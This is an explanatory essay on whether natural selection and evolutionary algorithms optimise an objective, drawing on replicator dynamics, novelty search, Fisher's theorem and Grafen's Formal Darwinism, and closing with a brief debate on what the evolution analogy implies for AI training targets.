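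Harper also shows that the metric is the same as the Fisher information metric from statistics, which measures how easily one could tell two nearby populations apart from a sample. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, use this connection to build an optimisation algorithm from a model of selection. The Shahshahani metric is less arbitrary than most, but whenever a process raises a function, one can choose a measure of distance that makes its direction the steepest. The more important finding is therefore that a single function rises at all.

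Selection can climb one function even when fitness depends on how common each type is. Bratus and his co-authors describe a model in which each type only helps its own kind, so its fitness f_i is a constant k_i times its share of the population. Payoffs between different types are zero, so the payoff table is symmetric and mean fitness never falls. The type with the largest product of k_i and starting share takes over. If the constants are 3, 2 and 1 and the types start at 20%, 50% and 30%, the products are 0.6, 1 and 0.3, so the second type wins. The population ends at a local maximum with a mean fitness of 2, although it would have reached 3 if the first type had won.

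### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock, paper, scissors breaks the symmetry completely. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each member of a population sticks to one move, then a move's fitness is the share of the population playing the move it beats minus the share playing the move that beats it. The fitness of rock, for example, is the share of scissors minus the share of paper.

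One player's winnings equal the other's losses, so the mean payoff is always zero. The replicator equation then reduces to dx_i/dt = x_i·f_i, so each share x_i grows or shrinks at a proportional rate equal to its fitness f_i. The proportional growth rate of the product of the three shares is the sum of their fitnesses, which is zero, so the product never changes.

Suppose rock starts at 50% and the others at 25% each, so the product of the three shares is 1/32. Rock has a fitness of 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so paper spreads and scissors declines. As paper becomes more common, rock declines too. The population later reaches 50% paper with 25% each of the others, then 50% scissors, then 50% rock again. The mixtures with a product of 1/32 form a closed loop around the point where each type makes up a third, and the population goes round this loop for ever.

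Fitness varies within the population throughout the loop, but mean fitness stays constant. At the starting point the variance is about 0.03, and with symmetric payoffs mean fitness would be rising at a rate equal to twice the variance. No other function of the population's state can rise all the way round the loop either, because the population returns to its starting state, where the function must have its original value.

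The perfect loop depends on the details of the model. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the population spirals in towards equal thirds; if it adds less, the population spirals out towards the edges, where one type at a time almost takes over. It also spirals outwards with the original payoffs if generations are separate. For example, if each type's share is multiplied once a generation by 1 plus its fitness, the factors at the starting point are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, and the product of the shares falls by about 6%. A real population is therefore unlikely to follow a perfect loop, though it may still cycle.

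The best-known case in the wild is the side-blotched lizard of western North America. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, but look like females and sneak matings. Orange males can take females from blue ones, yellow males can slip past orange ones, and blue males are good at keeping yellow ones away.

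Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed a population of these lizards in California from 1990 to 1995 and published the results in *Nature* in 1996. They estimated from field data how well males of each colour did against the others, and put the estimates into a game-theoretic model. The model predicted that the colour frequencies would oscillate, and over the six years they did. Each colour could spread when it was rare, but another could invade once it was common. This is good evidence that no colour is simply the fittest. However, six years covers only about one cycle, which is too short to show whether the population repeats the same loop or slowly spirals.

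### What a cycling process may still minimise

A population can settle even if its mean fitness does not keep rising, and some other quantity may then order its states. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another. It is the sum of x̂_i·ln(x̂_i/x_i), where x̂_i is type i's share of the population at equilibrium and x_i is its current share. The divergence is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

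Harper proves that this divergence falls near an equilibrium exactly when the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a group with the equilibrium mixture would do better, on average, than a population with any slightly different mixture. Differentiating the divergence and substituting the replicator equation shows that the divergence falls at a rate equal to the advantage the equilibrium mixture would have over the current population, so it falls when that advantage is positive.

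In a hypercycle, a ring of types that each depend on the one before, mean fitness can end up lower than it started even though the population's KL divergence from equilibrium falls to zero. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, analyse a three-type case with link strengths of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. The population settles at shares of about 33%, 28% and 39%, but mean fitness is highest at about 27%, 38% and 35%. If the population starts at the second mixture, its divergence falls from about 0.024 to zero, while its mean fitness ends at 0.098, down from 0.101.

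The 2026 book by Bratus and colleagues explains when this works by splitting any table of payoffs into a symmetric part and a part in which each party gains exactly what the other loses. Only the symmetric part affects how the distance to an equilibrium changes. In the original rock, paper, scissors game the symmetric part is zero, so the population's distance from equal thirds, measured by KL divergence, stays constant.

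The mathematician Charles Conley proved a much more general theorem. It applies to any process whose state changes continuously by a fixed rule, provided that the possible states form a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges), as the mixtures of three types do. Every such process has a function of its state that decreases over time except at recurrent states. A state is recurrent in Conley's sense if one can return to it by following the process for long stretches with jumps in between, however small the jumps have to be. The function is constant among recurrent states that can be reached from one another in this way.

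In the version of the game where wins add more than losses take away, Conley's function falls as the population spirals from near the edges to the centre. In the original version, the function is constant because every mixture recurs. Mixtures of all three types lie on loops. A population of only rock and paper moves towards all paper, but a tiny jump can bring in a few scissors, which then take over until another jump brings in rock.

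Calling Conley's function an objective would be misleading. Every process of the right kind has such a function, so having one does not distinguish processes that optimise from those that do not. The function is also constructed from where the process goes, like the function that is 1 for what a process actually does and 0 for everything else. Conley's function is more informative, though, because it separates the states a process leaves behind from those it can revisit.

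The KL divergence has a better claim to being an objective. One can calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs without running the process, so the divergence meets the requirement that an objective be fairly easy to work out from the mechanism. A fall in the divergence shows that selection tends to move the population towards a particular mixture. One could reasonably say that selection in the hypercycle minimises this divergence. It would then be hard to describe the minimising as a by-product of maximising mean fitness, because mean fitness can fall at the same time. But no organism in the population responds to the divergence, and the equilibrium mixture need not be good for any of them.

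### Whether cycles stop evolution from being an optimiser

Cycles like the lizard's underlie an argument against treating evolution as an optimiser. Physicists call a field of forces conservative if it is the gradient of a single function. A critic of comparisons between evolution and the training of AI systems argues that evolution is not conservative, and compares it to a theme-park river in which fans push the water around a level loop. A ball in the river drifts round for ever. At each point it could be described as rolling downhill, but no landscape can slope downhill all the way round a loop. Similarly, what selection favours depends on the organisms already present, so selection does not push populations towards a fixed target.

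One reply compares evolution to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the best way to play keeps changing during training, and a similar program could get stuck in a loop in a different game. Its training is still clearly a form of optimisation. One could say that its objective is always checkmate and that evolution's is always the spread of genes. The critic found this persuasive and gave up the idea that evolution is unique, although one difference remained, which is that a programmer can point to the rule for checkmate in the code and change it.

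This reply shows that optimisation does not require a gradient system, but it does not give evolution a fixed function to climb. In rock, paper, scissors, the rule for winning a round never changes, yet no move is best because each beats one move and loses to another. Similarly, selection may favour leaving more descendants in every generation without each generation ranking above the last on any single scale.

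Another reply is that evolution optimises locally. If the environment changes slowly enough, the variation in each generation is like a sample of the nearby slopes of the fitness landscape, and the population climbs them. Species such as the horseshoe crab and the coelacanth seem to have stayed near the same peak for a very long time. Changing the environment would then be like changing a neural network's training data, which can also make training cycle.

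This works well when the changes come from outside, such as a shift in climate. It works less well for the lizards, because the spread of one colour changes the slopes before the population can reach a peak. The critic's argument is also too broad, because a target that depends on the population need not lead to cycles. The model in which each type helps only its own kind has such a target and does not cycle. Selection optimises, in the sense of climbing something, in populations where the effects of the types on one another fit together into a single function, and not in others.

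### Searching for novelty

Engineers use artificial selection to design programs and machines. An evolutionary algorithm generates candidates, scores them with a fitness function, and makes altered copies of those that score well. The score usually measures how close a candidate is to doing what the engineer wants. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed dropping this measure and rewarding candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

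Their reason is that closeness to a target can be deceptive. Escaping a Chinese finger trap requires pushing the fingers further in, and a search that rewarded only outward movement would never find that solution.

Novelty search scores a candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of past candidates. Candidates that score above a threshold enter the archive. Suppose the behaviour is a robot's final position along a corridor, k is 2, and earlier robots stopped at 0, 1 and 2 metres. A robot that stops at 10 metres scores 8.5, the average of its distances to the robots at 2 and 1 metres. If later robots stop at 9 and 11 metres, another robot that stops at 10 metres will score only 0.5, because its two nearest neighbours are now the earlier robot at the same spot and one a metre away.

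The main test in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) was to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through two mazes, both with dead ends that led close to the goal. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Two methods used the same algorithm, which starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, but one rewarded robots for ending close to the goal and the other for ending where few robots had ended before. A third version selected robots at random.

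| | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. The robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it, and selecting for closeness removed those that moved away. In a second test, the networks controlled a simulated two-legged robot. Robots with networks evolved for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those with networks rewarded for distance.

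Novelty search depends on robots having to learn about the maze to reach new places. In the open maze, which had two walls removed, they did not need to, because a robot could end somewhere new by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction. The results also depend on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in very different places could look the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

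So the designers still built some of their purposes into the experiment. They chose final position as the behaviour because they cared about reaching a position, and they checked every robot against the goal to know when to stop. The results show that a search can reach a target without being rewarded for approaching it, but not that it can do so without any guidance from people who know what the target is.

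### Targets that were found by accident

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the effect of a target using Picbreeder, a website where users pick the images they like from a set and the program produces variations of them. Users can also continue from any image that someone else has published. A small network generates each image, and the networks grow by the same algorithm as in the maze tests.

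The experiment's targets were six images that users had already bred. A computer, instead of users, did the selecting by comparing candidates with the target. It had 20 attempts at each image, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
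| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Someone had kept each one because it was appealing, though it would have scored poorly in a comparison with the skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate comparison would hinder the search further, because it would penalise such ancestors more heavily. Even successful attempts usually produced networks much larger than the original. Those for the simple pattern averaged 19.5 functions, although 6 had been enough.

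The test is fair to the algorithm, which had produced all of these images before, but it is less fair as a comparison of searching with and without a target. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after somebody had found it. If Picbreeder's users started afresh, they would breed other images, and nobody expects them to breed the same skull again. The test gives better support to a narrower conclusion, that resemblance to the skull is a poor guide to which pictures will lead to it. Picbreeder's users also had tastes and sometimes plans, so their choices were not aimless, even if the site had no overall goal.

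In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to reproduce images from Picbreeder. The trained networks generated the same pictures as the evolved ones, so at least one method can produce these images when they are set as targets. But the trained networks were disorganised internally, whereas the evolved networks tended to handle features such as symmetry in one place. This supports the earlier finding about the size of the networks more than the finding about failure. The study compared only a few small networks, and the process that produced the better ones included human judgement at every step.

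### Selection by elimination

Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, question the ranking of candidates instead of the target. They start from two of Darwin's examples of the struggle for existence. When two dogs compete for scarce food, it matters which is better at getting it. A plant at the edge of a desert needs enough moisture to live, and its survival does not depend on how it compares with other plants. Mattiussi and Floreano call the first case selection and the second elimination. Most evolutionary algorithms model only selection, because they rank all the candidates.

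Elimination only requires a set of acceptable conditions, called a viability set. For an electronic amplifier, the conditions might be a maximum cost, a minimum gain and a maximum level of noise. An amplifier is eliminated if it fails any of them. Unlike a single score that combines cost, gain and noise, these conditions don't require deciding how much extra noise a lower price is worth. The conditions can also concern what a candidate does over time. A robot might be eliminated if it hits an obstacle or runs out of power away from its charger.

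The algorithm removes candidates that are not viable, lets the rest reproduce, and removes any offspring that are not viable. If too many remain, it discards some at random. It can then change the viability set and repeat the process. The full version also ranks candidates to select which ones reproduce, but giving them all the same score disables the ranking, so selection occurs only by elimination.

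One can still write down an objective function that assigns 1 to viable candidates and 0 to the rest. Like Boyd and Vandenberghe's constant function, it does not rank the survivors. Even so, if some survivors have offspring that are usually viable and others do not, the first group will spread. Mattiussi and Floreano accept that fitness in the biologist's sense depends on elimination as well as selection. In their scheme, this fitness results from the process, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

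Changing the viability set over time can reintroduce a target. Mattiussi and Floreano recommend starting with loose specifications and tightening them, because few early candidates would meet strict ones. Lowering the limit on noise every few generations will make the population quieter, much as minimising noise would, whereas a fixed limit creates no pressure to reduce noise below it.

### Whether novelty is itself an objective

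Lehman and Stanley write that their search has "no explicit objective" and also that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". These claims seem to conflict, because the program scores every candidate and favours those with high scores, as any other evolutionary algorithm does with its fitness function.

The best reply is that novelty does not give behaviours a fixed order. In the corridor example, the same behaviour, stopping at 10 metres, scored 8.5 at first and 0.5 later. A robot that reaches the goal for the hundredth time gets little credit for it. Novelty search resembles the lizards' mating system in this way, since a colour does better there when it is rare, and Lehman and Stanley mention selection for rare types as a natural parallel. Unlike the rock, paper, scissors population, which can return to earlier states, novelty search keeps an archive of past behaviours that lowers the reward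 for repeating them.

The critic can answer that the order is fixed if one ranks the whole situation and not just the behaviour, since each candidate's score is fully determined for a given population and archive. That is correct, but it doesn't identify a quantity that the search steadily raises. In an enclosed maze, novelty scores have to fall eventually, because there are only so many places to end up and the gaps between them fill in.

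The range of behaviours the search has found is a better candidate, but the search's success does not seem to depend on a quantity that only ever rises. If the archive never loses anything, the range can only grow, so it orders the states of the search from early to late, and one could say that novelty search maximises coverage. Lehman and Stanley also tried an archive limited to 250 entries, in which new entries replaced the oldest. The record of past behaviour could then shrink as well as grow, and the search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in about the same number of tests.

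Whether novelty search counts as optimisation depends on the definition. For Hubinger and colleagues it is an optimiser, because it searches for candidates that score highly on a function written in its code. By Flint's definition it is not an optimising system, at least if nobody stops it when it reaches the goal, because it spreads out over the possible behaviours instead of converging on a small set of them. If novelty is an objective, the program calculates it at every step, but it never gives the search a fixed endpoint.

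## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Populations that cycle, like the side-blotched lizards, show that selection does not always raise one fixed quantity. Yet textbooks on ecology and animal behaviour often state that natural selection maximises fitness, and biologists in those fields rely on this to predict what animals do. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly regard the statement as misleading. They disagree partly because the two groups mean different things by "maximise".

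### Four claims about maximising

In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims about whether natural selection maximises fitness. Two concern the mean fitness of a population and two the fitness of individual organisms. In each pair, one claim describes where evolution stops and the other which way it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
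| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the fittest feasible phenotype | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

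An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour. The claims about mean fitness go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 imagined a landscape in which height represents a population's mean fitness. Selection carries the population up the nearest slope to a peak, which may not be the highest. The claims about individuals are closer to economics, because an ecologist asks what an animal would do if it were rationally trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and predicts that real animals will behave that way.

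Wright's picture combines MAX-A and MAX-B, but neither implies the other. Selection could raise mean fitness whenever a population moves, yet the population could stop halfway up a slope. Every peak could be a resting place even if selection did not tend to move populations there. Likewise, neither MAX-C nor MAX-D implies the other.

Birch uses sickle-cell anaemia to show that claims about mean fitness do not imply claims about individuals. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist the disease. People with two copies have severe anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. Suppose the fitnesses are 9 with no copies, 10 with one and 1 with two. Selection then keeps the allele at a frequency of 10%. At that frequency, mean fitness is 9.1 and any change would lower it, as MAX-A requires. But only 18% of people have the fittest phenotype, so MAX-C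 is false.

MAX-B and MAX-D, the claims about direction, can also differ in whether they are true. If the allele starts at 50%, half of the population is resistant and mean fitness is 7.5. Selection then reduces the allele's frequency to 10%, which raises mean fitness to 9.1 but cuts the share of resistant people to 18%, so MAX-B is true of this population and MAX-D is false. The share falls because resistant parents do not always have resistant children. When two resistant people have children, a quarter of the children, on average, inherit two copies of the allele and have anaemia.

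Birch points out that MAX-A and MAX-C are compatible if they concern different timescales. Mean fitness might reach a maximum given the existing genes, while individuals approach the best phenotype only over the much longer time it takes for new genes to appear.

### When mean fitness rises and when it falls

Mean fitness does rise reliably in a simple kind of model, and the model's stable equilibria are maxima of mean fitness. The model assumes that fitness depends on a single gene, that organisms mate at random, that the types differ only in their chances of surviving to breed, and that these chances don't depend on how common each type is. The sickle-cell example satisfies all these assumptions. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch traces the proofs to 1959 and says that the result no longer holds in general if any of the assumptions is relaxed.

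Mean fitness can fall under natural selection when fitness depends on how two genes combine. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each gene, with alleles A or a and B or b, and fitness is 10 for AB, 9 for ab and 5 for the mismatched types Ab and aB. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 9.5. The AB organisms breed slightly more, so A and B both rise from 50% to 52.6%. But about half the matings are between AB and ab, and if offspring take each gene from either parent at random, half the offspring of these matings are mismatched. About a quarter of the new generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 8.4.

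In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran published a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. He concluded that Wright's landscape does not exist. Selection is the only cause of the change in gene frequencies in such models. A defender of MAX-B could blame Moran's results on the reshuffling of genes in each generation, but reshuffling does not change how common any allele is. Selection favours alleles whose present carriers do well, whatever combinations those alleles will end up in later.

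The Prisoner's Dilemma removes the reshuffling altogether. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose that organisms reproduce without mating, inherit one of the two strategies and meet at random, and that their payoffs are their fitnesses. If a share x of them cooperate, a cooperator's fitness is 3x and a defector's is 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Then

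mean fitness = x·3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

| Share of cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | none left | 1 | 1 |

Defectors are fitter than cooperators by 1 + x in every mixture, so under the replicator equation the share of cooperators falls from near 1 towards 0. Mean fitness falls with it, from about 3 towards 1, its lowest possible value. MAX-A and MAX-B are both false here, even though selection is the only process at work. MAX-C and MAX-D still hold, because defecting is an individual's best option whatever the others do.

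Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that mean fitness can be at its highest even when some individuals could do better. Suppose males and females must choose between two breeding sites. The north site gives males a fitness of 5 and females 2, the south site gives both 3, and males and females that choose different sites get 0. If everyone breeds in the north, mean fitness is 3.5, the highest possible, although females would do better if everyone bred in the south.

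Frequency-dependent selection does not always reduce mean fitness. In the earlier model, where each type helps its own kind, mean fitness can only rise. But Birch reports that more than fifty years of work on frequency-dependent models has generally found that mean fitness does not reliably increase and is rarely at a maximum at equilibrium. In some models, a population settles at a fitness minimum and then splits in two.

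### Fisher's fundamental theorem

These results seem to contradict Fisher's fundamental theorem, whose simple form covers types with constant fitness. In the general form, which the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher announced in 1930, a population's mean fitness at any time increases at a rate equal to the population's additive genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to guarantee that mean fitness never falls, but Fisher himself had constructed an example in which it does. He also rejected Wright's view that the theorem describes a population climbing to a peak.

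George Price proposed an explanation in 1972, which Warren Ewens later brought to the attention of population geneticists. Price argued that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. To separate out this part, one needs the average effect of an allele, which is roughly what one more copy of it adds to the fitness of an organism picked at random. Formally, the average effects are the numbers β that make the sums β_i + β_j fit the fitnesses of the genotypes as closely as possible, by the method of least squares. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that these sums account for. If p_i is the frequency of allele i, mean fitness is twice the sum of p_i·β_i. Both the frequencies and the average effects can change from one generation to the next, and the theorem counts only the change in frequencies. With separate generations, it becomes

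partial change = 2 Σ (p′_i − p_i)β_i = additive genetic variance / mean fitness

where p′_i is the new frequency.

In the sickle-cell example, when both alleles are at 50%, the average effects are 5.75 for the normal allele and 1.75 for the sickle-cell allele. Selection raises the normal allele's frequency by 13.3 percentage points in one generation. The partial change is 2 × 0.133 × (5.75 − 1.75), or about 1.07, which equals the additive variance of 8 divided by the mean fitness of 7.5. Mean fitness actually rises by only 0.89, because as the sickle-cell allele becomes rarer, a larger proportion of its copies are in people with one copy, and replacing it with the normal allele raises fitness less on average.

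In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partial and total changes in mean fitness have opposite signs. When half of the organisms cooperate, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3. If these values stayed fixed, the spread of defectors would raise mean fitness at a rate of about 0.56, which is the variance in fitness. But the spread of defectors also reduces the fitness of both types, which lowers mean fitness at a rate of about 1.31. Overall, mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.75.

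The theorem is correct, but it could still support MAX-B if the partial change were the part that selection causes. Grafen and the biologist Steven Frank treat it that way, and Ewens does not. Birch sides with Ewens because selection often changes the average effects as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection reduces everyone's payoff by making defectors common, so it would be strange to attribute the 0.56 to selection and the 1.31 to something else.

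Okasha had suggested that the partial change is the change due to selection in a constant environment, if each gene's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that this saves the principle only by making it trivial. In the sickle-cell example, the malaria and the fitness of each genotype stay the same, yet the difference between the two alleles' average effects shrinks from 4 to zero as the population approaches equilibrium. By Okasha's definition, selection changes the environment just by changing gene frequencies. The principle then guarantees a rise in fitness only if genes do not interact and fitness does not depend on frequency, a result biologists already knew.

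Okasha and Paternotte are more positive about the theorem. They think it identifies a tendency to raise mean fitness and states the condition for that tendency to be realised, namely that average effects stay constant. Ewens finds the theorem useful for a different reason, which is that one can calculate the partial change, but not the total change, without knowing who mates with whom. Neither reading implies that mean fitness must rise. Even if it always rose, it could stop short of its maximum.

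### The streetcar theory

Defenders of maximisation have had more success with individual fitness. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops depend on the details of the genes, but the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, in which every organism does as well as it can, given what the others do.

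On this view the sickle-cell equilibrium is only temporary. Suppose a mutation produces an allele that gives resistance to malaria without causing anaemia, so that anyone who carries it has a fitness of 10. Mean fitness in the existing population is 9.1, so the new allele spreads until everyone is resistant. If "stable" means that no feasible mutant can invade, the original equilibrium was never stable, so it is not a counterexample to MAX-C.

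This is a good defence of MAX-C as a claim about the very long run, but the population reaches the final stop only if the right mutation occurs and selection on the trait stays the same for long enough. The biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose results resemble Hammerstein's, expect populations in newly colonised habitats to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. Mutation is also essential to the theory, so the theory does not show that selection alone tends to maximise anything. Nor does it show that mean fitness is maximised, since the final stop in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the population in which everyone defects.

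### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to connect selection to the best phenotype without relying on mutation. One half of the project is an equation of Price's that describes how selection changes inherited quantities. Let p be any number that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the share of an individual's gene copies that are a certain allele. If w is an individual's number of offspring and transmission is unbiased, then

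change in the mean of p = covariance of w and p / mean of w

Suppose one of two asexual organisms has the allele and leaves 3 offspring, while the other lacks it and leaves 1. The covariance is 0.5 and the mean number of offspring is 2, so the allele's frequency rises by 0.25. Counting gives the same result, since 1 of the 2 parents and 3 of the 4 offspring have the allele.

The other half comes from economics. Grafen specifies a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, which in the simplest version is expected relative fitness. He then proves links between the two halves, using two concepts of his own. There is scope for selection if the mean of some possible p would change. There is potential for positive selection if some phenotype in the set is being favoured, or would be if it were present. In any population, one of three situations holds:

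- If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness.

A population with neither scope nor potential therefore consists entirely of individuals with the best phenotype. This appears to prove MAX-C, at least for a world without mutation. That would be surprising, because without mutation a population should stay at the sickle-cell equilibrium forever.

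This is because Grafen's scope for selection includes imaginary quantities. At the sickle-cell equilibrium no real allele is changing in frequency, but people differ in fitness, so one can invent a quantity p that would change. The equilibrium therefore counts as having scope. Conversely, a population in which everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele has neither scope nor potential, since all are equally fit and nothing fitter is available. Yet after one round of mating only half of the offspring have one copy, and selection begins. Birch concludes that lacking scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Grafen himself pointed out these cases and admitted that they cast doubt on the value of the links.

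Okasha and Paternotte object that the links would hold even if genetic obstacles constantly prevented the best phenotype from spreading. So the links cannot justify ecologists' assumption that such obstacles are rare. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the evidence for it is the success of the research that relies on it. Grafen's proofs also do not establish whether populations approach the best phenotype. In rock, paper, scissors, each strategy spreads when it is favoured, as the links require, but the population keeps cycling through the three strategies.

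In 2006 Grafen extended the project to social behaviour, proving the links with inclusive fitness in place of an organism's own reproduction. Inclusive fitness adds the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. His colleagues Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested in 2011 that the project could also cover frequency dependence by treating the current mixture of phenotypes as part of the environment. The best phenotype may then change from one generation to the next. This may be unavoidable, but it means that the population is following a maximum that changes as the population changes.

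The links may be more useful as a definition of fitness than as a proof of maximisation. Okasha and Paternotte show that any two quantities that satisfy the link for varying individuals can differ only by a constant. A biologist who wants to say that organisms behave as if maximising something, and wants that link to hold, therefore has almost no choice of quantity.

### Organisms as agents

Even a proof of MAX-C would not show that selection has a goal, because MAX-C concerns organisms. Okasha rejects the idea that the evolutionary process has a goal but defends the practice of treating organisms as if they were agents pursuing fitness. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for it to literally want this, but the explanation correctly describes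 the advantage that led the behaviour to evolve.

Okasha defends speaking of an organism's goals as well as its traits' functions, because a function belongs to one trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Treating an organism as an agent assumes that all its traits contribute to the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. This empirical assumption is sometimes false. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm, but more of their offspring inherit the X chromosome. Their sperm production therefore works against the reproduction that their mating behaviour promotes.

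Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant. Biologists who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand its behaviour. Such cases are exceptions, according to Okasha, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress most conflicts between their genes.

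Selection has no comparable unity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is useful to describe each defector as an agent making the best of its situation, but describing selection as an agent that wants high fitness would wrongly predict cooperation. In the fruit fly, selection favours genes that reduce the number of sperm and also favours genes that suppress those genes. Saying that selection wants whatever spreads adds nothing to saying that it spreads.

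### Selection of and selection for

Biologists can say what a trait was selected for without implying that selection has aims. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober explained this usage with a child's toy, a closed tube with several shelves. Each shelf has smaller holes than the one above. The tube contains balls of various sizes, and the smallest all happen to be green. When the tube is shaken, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through by being small, not by being green. Similarly, selection favoured animals with hearts that pump blood and make a thumping noise, but it was selection for the pumping, not the noise.

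Jerry Fodor disputed this distinction in a 2008 article and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which he wrote with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Where frogs evolved, the flies were also the small dark moving things, so snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things brought exactly the same reproductive success. A breeder could intend to favour one of these traits, but selection has no intentions. A law of nature could separate them by linking only one to success, but Fodor thought no such laws existed, because the value of a trait depends too much on circumstances. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot establish which trait selection favoured.

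Sober and others replied that traits that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. An animal would survive if its heart pumped silently, but not if it thumped without pumping. This difference requires only that pumping moves the blood in this kind of animal, which an experiment could confirm. It doesn't require an intention or a law that covers every species.

The reply is convincing for the heart. The frog is harder because both descriptions refer to real causes. Small dark moving things trigger the snap, and the food in the flies nourishes the frog. There may be no further fact about which of these selection was "really" for, but a biologist who knows both is not missing anything. The same is true of traits that cannot occur separately even in principle, such as having three sides and having three angles. Fodor was right that selection cannot distinguish between such traits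 the way a breeder can in thought, but this counts against attributing a mind to selection, not against the theory of natural selection.

*The natures of selection* (2010) argues that Sober sometimes equates selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for particular properties. Sober compares fitness to life expectancy, which summarises the effects of many causes. Suppose long legs make some wolves faster but easier for prey to see, and the two effects on fitness cancel exactly. There is then selection for speed and against visibility, yet long-legged and short-legged wolves have the same fitness. If fitness is a summary of this kind, it is unclear how there could be selection for fitness itself.

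### Fitness as a target or a measure

Kaj Sotala argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target. He was responding to the argument that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI system may likewise not pursue what its training rewarded. Sotala objected that evolution never optimised for fitness as such. At any time it favours particular traits, such as longer legs or a taste for sugar, and fitness describes how strongly it favours them. When circumstances change, it may favour others.

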